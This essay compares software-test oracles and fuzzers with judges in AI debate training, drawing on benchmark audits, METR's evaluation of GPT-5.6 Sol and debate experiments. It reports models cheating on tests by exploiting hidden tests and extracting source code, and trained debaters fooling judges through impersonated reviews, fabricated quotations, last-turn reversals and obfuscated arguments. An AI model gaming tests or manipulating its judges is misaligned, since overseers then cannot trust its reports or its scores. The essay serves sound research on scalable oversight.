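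Donaldson's group found similar errors in commercial tools that check whether a hardware design does the same thing as a program. Chip companies rely on these tools when they approve a design. The group gave the tools complicated designs built to be equivalent to very simple ones, and some of the tools gave the wrong verdict. Donaldson is not fully convinced that such bugs pose much danger in practice, because a proof written in good faith is unlikely to depend on an obscure fault in the checker.

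Ordinary software tests are wrong much more often. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that AI companies used as a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem comes from a bug report in an open-source project. A model has to fix the code, and the fix counts as correct only if it passes tests the model can't see, which act as the oracle.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a review of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified every fault they reported. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of the problems, or about 82. This rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI selected problems that the model had often failed,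 and flawed tests are one reason why models fail. If the other 362 problems had no such flaws, the rate for the whole set would be about 16 percent.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was that the tests required a particular implementation of the fix. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests required features that weren't in the description. One description called for fixing a single fault, but the tests covered three.

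Strict tests like these can also favour models that were trained on the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. One required an option called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the option from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and counted 249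 as broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's estimate of about 30 percent lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so any broken tasks among them would raise the figure.

Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro were too weak and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1 percent. Both groups examined the same tasks with the same list of possible flaws, so even experts who study a test closely can disagree about whether it checks enough.

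### When the searcher exploits the test

How much an oracle's errors matter depends on what is searching. A fuzzer looks for inputs that the oracle will count as failures, so it tends to collect false alarms, like the thousands of harmless differences between JavaScript engines. A model trying to pass a test benefits instead from failures the oracle misses. It can also read the files around the test to work out how the scoring works, which ordinary fuzzers don't do.

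METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, met this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

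When METR counted these attempts as failures, which is its normal practice, Sol's time horizon came to about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

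The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts were the same. The automatic scoring could not determine which estimate was right, because that depended on what the task setters would accept as a solution. METR also had to detect the cheating before deciding how to count it, and any cheating it missed would have counted as success in all three calculations.

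Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, also had trouble with SWE-Bench Pro and dropped it before OpenAI's audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. An oracle that works well with a fuzzer may therefore be inadequate for a capable model that is trying to pass. A debate judge has to deal with two such models at once, since each debater is rewarded for winning.

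### What remains of the contrast

When an oracle is wrong, it is usually wrong in the same way every time, though results can vary from one computer to another. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench failed for no good reason on certain operating systems or Python versions. Engineers can usually remove such variation by running the tests in the same set-up each time.

The result also doesn't depend on how well anyone argues. A long answer may sway a debate judge, but a sorting test gives the same result for a routine whether its explanation is one line or fifty pages. A model can still defeat the test, as Sol did, but it has to find a technical weakness, and others can still inspect its code.

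Once people know about an error, they can often correct the oracle and rerun it on everything it has already checked. The Lean developers released a kernel fix one hour after receiving the bug report, and anyone can use the fixed kernel to recheck an old proof. After Google bought the company behind GraphicsFuzz, Donaldson's team turned the bugs it had found into permanent tests that drivers for a major graphics standard must pass.

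Such repairs depend on someone noticing the error, which can take a long time. Three experts screened every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in August 2024, and AI companies relied on it for a year and a half before OpenAI published its audit.

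## How a debate judge decides, and how often it errs

During debate training, the judge is usually a language model, because training requires verdicts on far more debates than people could read. The judge receives the transcript with instructions on what to look for, and normally sees the debaters' public statements but not their private reasoning. It bases its verdict on what it learned in its own training and on text from two systems that are each rewarded for winning.

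An error by a fuzzer's oracle usually just wastes a tester's time, but when a debate judge errs, the debater who wins is rewarded, and training then makes it argue that way more often. The judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate afterwards.

### How a small error rate grows

Suppose a judge accepts a wrong argument with a probability of only 0.02. A debater that tries one wrong argument will almost certainly lose. If it tries 100, and the judge's verdicts on them are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent.

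Real verdicts are seldom independent, since the verdict on one argument usually gives some information about the verdict on the next. Suppose the judge accepts every argument on one question in fifty and makes no mistakes on the others. Its average error rate is still 2 percent, but 100 arguments about the same question work no better than one, so the chance of success stays at 2 percent. The 87 percent figure is therefore much too high for 100 rewordings of one argument, but more realistic for 100 arguments that differ in substance.

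In training, dependence between verdicts can also help the liar, because a trick that works on one question may work on many. Suppose 1 percent of a debater's false arguments use a special style that wins 60 percent of the time, and the rest win 2 percent of the time. A test of the judge before training would measure an error rate of about 2.6 percent. If each round of training then changes the frequency of each style in proportion to how often it wins, the special style's share grows from 1 percent to 23 percent after one round and 90 percent after two. The judge's error rate rises to 15 percent and then 54 percent, although the judge hasn't changed. Real training takes much smaller steps and the opponent learns too, but training still favors the styles that win more often.

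Average accuracy is a misleading way to rate a judge, because debaters will learn to give the most persuasive answer. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, therefore proposed rating a debate design by the accuracy of that answer. The same problem can arise without an opponent. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models that learn from their own verdicts without reference answers, and found that a model's verdict on an answer it has just read is not a reliable sign of whether the answer is correct.

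### Why asking again helps so little

A fuzzer also makes many attempts against an imperfect check, so the same arithmetic applies to its false alarms. Suppose each run has a 2 percent chance of looking like a failure because the computer was busy and the program ran out of time. After 100 runs, the chance of at least one such alarm is 87 percent. The tester then reruns the program on the same input. A real crash normally happens again, but the chance that a busy computer causes three more false alarms in a row is 0.02³, or eight in a million. Rerunning takes very little computing time and removes most accidental false alarms, but it doesn't remove those caused by a mistaken rule, such as a rule that flags harmless differences between JavaScript engines.

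A debate judge deciding whether a new law will reduce burglary has no program to run. The judge can reread the transcript, but whatever persuaded the judge the first time, perhaps a confident tone or a plausible false step, is still there, so rereading removes only the randomness in the judge's own answers.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of language models as judges, suggests that repeated votes from the same model add little. For juries made up of such votes, it estimated the correlation between the jurors' errors, where 0 means that the errors are independent and 1 means that the jurors always err together. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models on a benchmark called LLMBar, and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the stronger MiniMax models.

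*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much these correlations reduce the benefit of extra votes. With K votes and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average vote is [1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K times that of a single vote. Eight independent votes would cut the variance to an eighth. At a correlation of 0.95, 96 percent of the variance remains, so eight votes are worth about as much as one. At 0.7, they are worth about 1.4 independent votes.

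Using a better judge helps more than asking the same judge repeatedly, but it doesn't eliminate the weaknesses. In the same audit, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32 percent of cases when two answers swapped places, and the MiniMax models did so in 12 to 15 percent. Bias towards length, measured by padding answers with harmless filler, was 0.55 for the smallest model and roughly 0.13 for MiniMax. Even one such weakness is enough for a debater to exploit in training, if it can do so reliably.

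### People judging slanted debates

Early results with real judges were encouraging, but the benefit of debate depended on the setting. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped judges who could not see the text in dispute, and that human judges were more accurate than model judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reported that when judge and debaters had the same information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

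*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a debater can gain votes from people through presentation alone. The debates were about four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the case, made its accusation, and then replied to the other. The models could interpret the evidence as they liked but could not invent any.

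For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, making 68 in all. In each manipulated debate, they gave one side a rhetorical device from the table below. That side accused the real culprit in half of these debates, so the researchers could separate the effect of the device from the effect of being right.

| Device | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points |
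|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Used information introduced early to frame what came later | 9.2 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man | 7.1 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added nothing | 7.2 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 |

The analysis covered 369 people, who each read one debate and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. Across all four devices, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that had the device (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure is half the difference between a side's share of the verdicts when it has the device and its share when the opponent has it, so moving the device from one side to the other shifts the share by about 17 points. None of the four devices had a statistically significant effect by itself.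 The experiment was too small to detect their separate effects, and it can't show whether verbosity works better than fallacies.

The 8.6-point shift is probably larger than a random attempt at rhetoric would produce, because Liu and colleagues first tested every manipulated debate on six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed it the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. This selection is a flaw in an estimate of how persuasive jargon usually is, but it brings the test closer to debate training, which also keeps what works on a judge and discards the rest.

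The second feature matters more. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so an opponent facing a straw man argument was still replying to the original version and could not point out the trick. The central hope of debate is that the opponent will point out such tricks. The experiment shows that people can be manipulated by a text in the form of a debate, but it leaves open how much of the 8.6 points a live opponent could win back.

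Pointing out the trick may help. When participants were asked about bias after giving their verdicts, 30 percent correctly identified the manipulated side. They had voted for it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent among the others. But some people may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. This gap is larger than the effect of any device. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, so the comparison is between two stories in which the truthful side spoke first and two in which it spoke second. If the first two stories were easier, that alone could produce much of the gap.

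### People judging ordinary debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) published a more hopeful result in the same month, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it supported exploratory research into such flights and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. The two wrote simultaneously in each round, so neither had the last word.

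Each judge chose a statement and gave a confidence score, read the debate, and chose again. About half the judges started with a correct general belief about the subject (for example, that supersonic aircraft exist) and half with a false one. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, where the judge could question the consultant, accuracy did not meaningfully change (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after), but the judges became more confident.

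These figures are an imperfect comparison of the two methods because the debate group started ten points lower, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and so had more room to improve. The study had 507 human judges across five experiments, or about 100 in each, so a result of 57.6 percent is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. Judges' confidence partly predicted their accuracy. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 61.3 percent were right overall, compared with 74 percent of those who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

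The two October papers seem to disagree about whether people can judge debates because they measured different things. Carro and colleagues compared judges before and after reading a debate. Liu and colleagues had everyone read a debate, and compared judges of an ordinary debate with judges of a slanted one. A debate can give people useful information and still contain tricks that reduce the benefit.

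A rough calculation shows how the two effects might combine, assuming that the 8.6-point effect measured on detective stories also holds for debates about supersonic flight. If 57.6 percent of judges side with the truth after an ordinary debate, and a rhetorical device on the false side lowers that share by 8.6 points, 49 percent still side with the truth. That is more than the 41.3 percent who did before the debate, so the judges have gained from reading it. In training, however, the liar wins more often and earns more reward once the share falls below 50 percent. A shift of this size could therefore leave people better informed while teaching the debaters to lie. If the honest side used the same devices, the effects might cancel out, but both debaters would then be learning rhetoric.

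Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the average case. Their debaters did not try thousands of arguments to find the ones that worked on a particular audience.

### Models judging the same debates

AI judges gained much less. The table shows the accuracy of six models that judged the debates without being told what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
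|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models had probably learned the facts in training, so the debate gave them little new information and could still mislead them. Gemma, a very small model, ended up performing no better than chance.

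The researchers also instructed models to start from a true or a false belief about the subject, so that they would judge more as the human judges did. The results were again mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50 to 60 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy hardly changed overall, but it fell from 13 to 8 percent among judges given a false belief. The instruction told models to argue from the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason, so some judges may have kept a false belief because they were following the first part of the instruction.

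The pattern fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. People knew much less about these subjects than Claude Opus 4.5 did, while several of the AI judges knew nearly as much as Claude did. Carro and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative because they did not vary the knowledge gap directly.

### What trained debaters learn

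The debaters in both October experiments were following prompts. To find out whether debaters pick up manipulative habits by themselves, researchers have to train them. Two groups did this in 2026 using mathematics problems, so they could compare every verdict with the correct answer.

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where Bob criticises Alice's solutions, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. As a baseline, the researchers trained Alice with the same judge but without Bob. Her reward kept rising throughout training, but her accuracy peaked early and then fell.

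The transcripts show how she did it. Alice began to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, as if someone had already reviewed her work. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60 percent of the way nearly all did. She also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes said the problem was faulty. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Taking eight votes on each solution did not help, as one would expect if the judge made the same mistake each time.

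With Bob in the game, these impersonations did not take over, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob, and then held up. When the researchers rewarded Alice directly for correct answers, she reached 77.3 percent, so adding Bob closed about 45 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more valuable than the higher peak. Someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, because they can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

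Alice's bad habits may have appeared later partly because of slower learning. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. These changes would postpone some of the exploitation even if Bob contributed nothing. The higher peak is harder to explain this way.

Bob was instructed to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded anything, because he was rewarded only when the judge voted against Alice. Some of his objections identified real gaps in her reasoning, but others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won him a majority of the votes.

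Bob behaved worse when the judge was weaker. In a further experiment, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob then fabricated quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed, in bold type and capital letters, that she had misread the question. The judge was easily fooled. Even so, Alice was more accurate than when she trained alone with the same weakened judge.

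Kenton and colleagues also found evidence that tricks learned on one question carry over to others. When they repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than one trained on the full set. A model rewarded for convincing the judge lost far less of its ability to do so on new problems. They suggest that the judge makes similar mistakes on every question, while each piece of mathematics has to be learned separately. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour everywhere.

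In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used easier problems and a judge much weaker than the debaters. A proposer wrote a solution and a critic attacked it. In the longer version of the game, the proposer then replied and the critic responded last. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, and with the weak judge it rose more than in consultancy. But after about 50 training steps of the longer game, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions.

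The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. In the longer game, it also learned what the researchers call a back-stab. It first agreed that the proposal looked correct, then declared it incorrect in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same thing happened more slowly when the researchers replaced the judge with a model as strong as the debaters.

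The proposer kept improving while the judge got worse because training depends on which of the proposer's attempts win more often, and the judge can be wrong most of the time without reversing that order. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones, but accepts only 20 percent and 5 percent once the critic has learned its new style. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one, so the proposer still gains by being right. Alice's impersonations did a different kind of damage, because they won votes for wrong answers.

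In either case, a critic that can get the judge to reject any correct solution is a serious problem for someone who wants to rely on the verdict.

The results come from a single training run per condition, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They attribute the critic's behaviour to two rules, that the critic isn't rewarded for honesty and that it speaks last. Bob played under the same rules in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge remained reliable, so the rules can't be the whole cause. That experiment had a stronger judge, harder problems and a word limit for Bob. In earlier trials without the limit, Bob had also learned to overwhelm the judge.

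### Juries

The most obvious remedy is to use more than one judge. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. The argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how independent the jurors are.

If three jurors decide by majority vote and each independently accepts a wrong argument with probability 0.02, the chance that at least two accept it is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12 percent. A debater with 100 independent wrong arguments then has an 11 percent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 87 percent against a single juror. With seven jurors, the chance that at least four accept a wrong argument is about 0.0005 percent, and a debater with 10,000 such arguments has only about a 5 percent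 chance of success. If the jurors always make the same mistakes, the chance with 100 arguments stays at 87 percent, whatever the size of the jury.

A debater trained to win over a majority of jurors earns nothing for an argument that fools only one, so it will learn arguments that fool most of them at once. Jurors who seemed fairly independent before training may turn out to share the weaknesses that the debater learns to exploit.

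Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. For human judges, they grouped the verdicts from their debate experiments and took the majority in each group. Group accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result in the study.

Most of that improvement came from the debate. In the pool the groups were drawn from, 61.3 percent of individual judges were right after reading a debate, so simple voting added about one point and weighted voting about four. If the judges had erred independently, a majority of three should have been right about 67 percent of the time. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which would mean weighted voting got two more groups right than simple voting. Weighting by confidence is promising, but the evidence for it is thin, and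 it would be less reliable if a debater could learn to make judges confident.

Letting the human judges talk to each other did not help. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent after the debate and 62.2 percent after discussion.

For AI judges, no form of voting produced a significant gain, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers told a narrow majority of each panel to start from the same belief, true or false. Voting could therefore preserve a shared error, much as Voudouris and colleagues would predict. When the judges had to discuss and agree, accuracy fell to 44 percent, from 49 percent without discussion. More than half of the judges in the minority changed sides, compared with 5 percent of those in the majority.

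In three-judge panels that did not have to agree, 26 percent of minority judges with the right answer abandoned it, compared with 18 percent of those with the wrong answer. In panels that combined different models with different personas, these figures were almost exactly reversed. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 percent. Because these panels varied both models and personas, the experiment can't separate their effects. It also did not test varied judges voting separately, the arrangement best supported by the theory.

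*SLMJury* included mixed juries whose members voted separately, though they judged answers, not debates. The best jury of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, and the best single judge 89.55 percent. The strongest models shared most of their mistakes, so adding two more judges tripled the number of judgments but barely improved accuracy. Mixed juries in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also did worse than they would have if their members' errors had been independent. A useful jury would need members who fail on different questions, and choosing them requires knowing which questions each one gets wrong.

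### Changing the rules of the debate

The debaters can also give the judge more help. Kenton and colleagues found that, with their weakened judge, letting Alice answer Bob's criticism kept verdicts more reliable and raised her accuracy nearly to its level with the ordinary judge and no reply. The replies were full of capital letters and accusations against Bob, so it is unclear why they helped. Early trials with the ordinary judge showed no benefit from replies.

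*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a substitute for training that takes less compute. A model generates N attempts and keeps the one that does best with the judge, which puts the calculation with 100 arguments into practice. This method improved overall accuracy on programming, puzzles and formal proofs, but in some settings the selected attempts exploited the judge. Extra rounds of debate reduced this exploitation.

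Gould and colleagues got about the same benefit from a fixed critic as from one they optimised along with the proposer. But in early trials by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic was no better than none, so they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. A fixed critic may cope with choosing the best of N attempts, which can only find behaviour the model already produces occasionally, but not with training, which can build up new behaviour over time.

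Restricting the debaters also partly works. Bob's 150-word limit stopped him from overwhelming the judge with text, but a subtle error in a long solution may take more words to explain. Wells and colleagues suggest heavily penalizing objections that the proposer can show are spurious, and having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. They had not tested either change, and they worry that each fix will lead to a subtler trick.

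For human judges, Liu and colleagues propose checklists like those researchers have suggested for courtrooms. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity. But careful readers may be more likely both to notice physical evidence and to reach the right verdict, so telling everyone to look for it might help less than this gap suggests.

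Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic, Bob, could learn to lead the judge to the right verdict on their mathematics problems by rewarding him when he succeeded. This seems the simplest way to train a critic, but it requires known answers, which debate is supposed to do without. Bob learned to assess solutions well when he was rewarded just for saying whether they were correct, but he improved only slowly when the reward depended on the judge reaching the correct verdict. They don't know whether the judge was too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or too unlikely to change its verdict. Bob could often tell that a solution was wrong and still fail to convince the judge.

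## Targets that hide their faults

A liar in a debate tries to keep the opponent from finding the flaw in their argument. Most programs are not designed to hide their flaws. An image viewer that crashes on a damaged file, for example, crashes whether the file comes from a fuzzer or from a customer. However, security researchers have deliberately built some programs to mislead fuzzers.

### Programs built to defeat fuzzers

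Attackers use fuzzers too, because a bug that crashes a program may also let them take control of it. They usually have only the binary, the compiled form in which companies ship software, but many fuzzers work on binaries. Companies have long scrambled their binaries to make them hard for people to read. In *AntiFuzz*, Güler, Aschermann and colleagues (2019) found that this gives little protection against fuzzers, which mostly run the code without trying to understand it. They scrambled a tiny program that crashes when it receives the letters "crsh", and all four tools they tried still found the crash.

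Güler and colleagues then surveyed 19 such tools to find out what the tools do depend on. They identified four assumptions and found that every tool relies on at least one. Their own tool, AntiFuzz, changes a program so that all four are false.

| What bug-finding tools assume | What AntiFuzz makes the program do |
|---|---|
| An input that reaches new code is worth pursuing | Run a different selection of useless code for almost every input |
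| A crash is visible from outside | Catch its own crashes and exit normally |
| The program can run hundreds or thousands of times a second | Pause whenever the input is malformed, which is common in fuzzing and rare in ordinary use |
| A logic solver can work out which input leads to a given piece of code | Encrypt and decrypt the input, and compare hashes (scrambled values that are very hard to reverse) |

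Eight tools found the "crsh" bug within minutes in the unprotected program, but none found it in 100 hours with all four defences switched on. Güler and colleagues also used LAVA-M, a set of four ordinary utilities with artificial bugs. A single fuzzer found 1,926 bugs in one of the unprotected utilities, but no fuzzer found a bug in any of the four protected versions within 24 hours.

AntiFuzz conceals crashes and also keeps fuzzers from testing most of a program's code. In a separate test on eight other utilities, it typically cut the amount of code that fuzzers reached by 90 to 95 percent. Adding the protection to each LAVA-M program took at most ten minutes, and a standard benchmark showed no noticeable slowdown in normal use.

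In *FuzziFication*, Jung, Hu and colleagues (2019) assumed that attackers would know about the protection and try to remove it with standard analysis tools. A simple pause would be easy to spot and delete, so they put lengthy calculations into rarely used code, such as error handling, and made other parts of the program depend on the results. They also added many branches that send the program down a different path after any small change to the input.

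Jung and colleagues ran four popular fuzzers on nine real programs and on LAVA-M. Their protection reduced the number of paths the fuzzers discovered by 70.3 percent and the number of crashes in the real programs by 93.0 percent. On LAVA-M, the fuzzers found 67.5 percent fewer bugs. These reductions are smaller than those AntiFuzz achieved, probably in part because the protection did not hide the crashes themselves.

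Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt (2018), in *Chaff Bugs*, proposed the opposite approach of giving attackers too many bugs. An attacker who finds a crash still has to work out whether it is exploitable, which is slow and mostly manual. They added thousands of harmless bugs to real software, including the web server nginx. Some of these bugs overwrite only memory the program never uses, and others can write only values known to be safe. If a program has 10 exploitable bugs and 5,000 planted ones, and all are equally easy to find, an attacker who picks one at random has a 0.2 percent chance of picking an exploitable one.

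Existing analysis tools classified the planted bugs as exploitable, but Hu and colleagues left open whether an attacker could learn to recognise them by traces of the automatic process that made them. Güler and colleagues doubt that the method would hold up. Fuzzers already produce hundreds or thousands of crashes for each real bug, so attackers are used to sorting through them. A later compiler change could also make a harmless bug dangerous.

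Fuzzers can be deceived, though these experiments tested the tools of 2018 and 2019. Güler and colleagues expected a long arms race, in which better fuzzers might recognise the useless code by its statistical patterns. They also thought a skilled person could remove AntiFuzz fairly easily, and recommended combining it with older methods that make code hard to read.

### The developer's clean copy

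These defences hinder outsiders but not the developers who have to fix the program. The developers compile it twice, fuzz the unprotected version, and release the protected one. Jung and colleagues suggest also giving the unprotected version to trusted outside testers, who can report bugs before attackers find them.

Bob, the honest debater, is in the outsider's position. He has only the argument that Alice chose to present, and she has an incentive to make it hard to attack. Nobody holds a plainer version that a trusted party could examine for him. In some ways he is worse off than the attacker of a program protected by AntiFuzz. AntiFuzz adds a layer to a program that would work without it, and a patient analyst can remove that layer. If Alice's case for a false answer consists of a thousand tangled steps, there may be no simpler case to uncover.

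Alice may not know where her own argument fails, either. For a liar, making such an argument is one of the most effective tactics that researchers have found in debates between people.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The researchers wanted non-expert judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes.

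At first the dishonest debaters avoided refutation by dodging questions and changing the subject, so the researchers made the rules stricter. Debaters then had to split their arguments into small claims, and the debate narrowed to one of them, as in the prime-counting game.

Bob won that game because he knew which half of the range had the wrong count. Barnes, playing both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes, could not say which step was wrong in an argument she had written for the wrong answer. The argument used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. She was fairly sure that it failed, because without friction its conclusion would make a perpetual motion machine possible.

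In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this problem was general. As far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They named these "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments for a false claim in which neither debater can find the faulty step.

Someone can know that an argument fails without knowing where, just as they can know that a number is not prime without knowing its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal the factors, 7 and 13. They are easy to find because 91 is small. For RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge, a similar test quickly shows that factors exist, but nobody has found them.

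Barnes and Christiano imagine a debater who claims that RSA-2048 is prime. The debater picks a number X and claims both that no factor is smaller than X and that no factor is larger. At least one of these claims must be false. An opponent who could reliably tell which one to challenge, for any X, could find the factors, which is believed to be far beyond any existing computer. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because an honest argument about RSA-2048 looks quite different, but honest and dishonest physics arguments were much harder to tell apart.

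### One bad step in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for these arguments that is easiest to follow in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and that neither debater can settle. She then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose claim 1 is A and claim 2 is "if A, then F", where F is false. Together they imply F, so they can't both be true. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of the claims is therefore false, claim 2 if A is true and claim 1 if A is false, and Bob has no better than an even chance of naming it.

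Alice can split each claim again in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. In ordinary language the method is less exact. The liar looks for subclaims that sound relevant, would help the case if true, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.

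Suppose for simplicity that the argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is bad. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a 0.1 percent chance of hitting the bad one. Alice wins 999 of every 1,000 debates on average, and training rewards her each time. When Bob does hit the bad step, he learns little, because it will be somewhere else in the next argument. There is no single winning objection for him to learn, unlike in an ordinary exploration failure, where more training would help if it eventually produced that objection.

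The judge is hardly better off, even if jargon and confident language can't sway them. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that the argument is sound and that it has one bad step. If the judge checks one random step and finds nothing wrong, the probability of a bad step falls only from 50 to 49.97 percent. The judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95 percent chance of finding the bad step, if there is one.

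A fuzzer doing several hundred runs a second could finish this search of 1,000 cases in a few seconds, and the oracle would flag the one that failed. Debate is meant for questions where each check needs a person's attention or further argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can check nearly every step doesn't need a clever form of debate. Both sides could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them.

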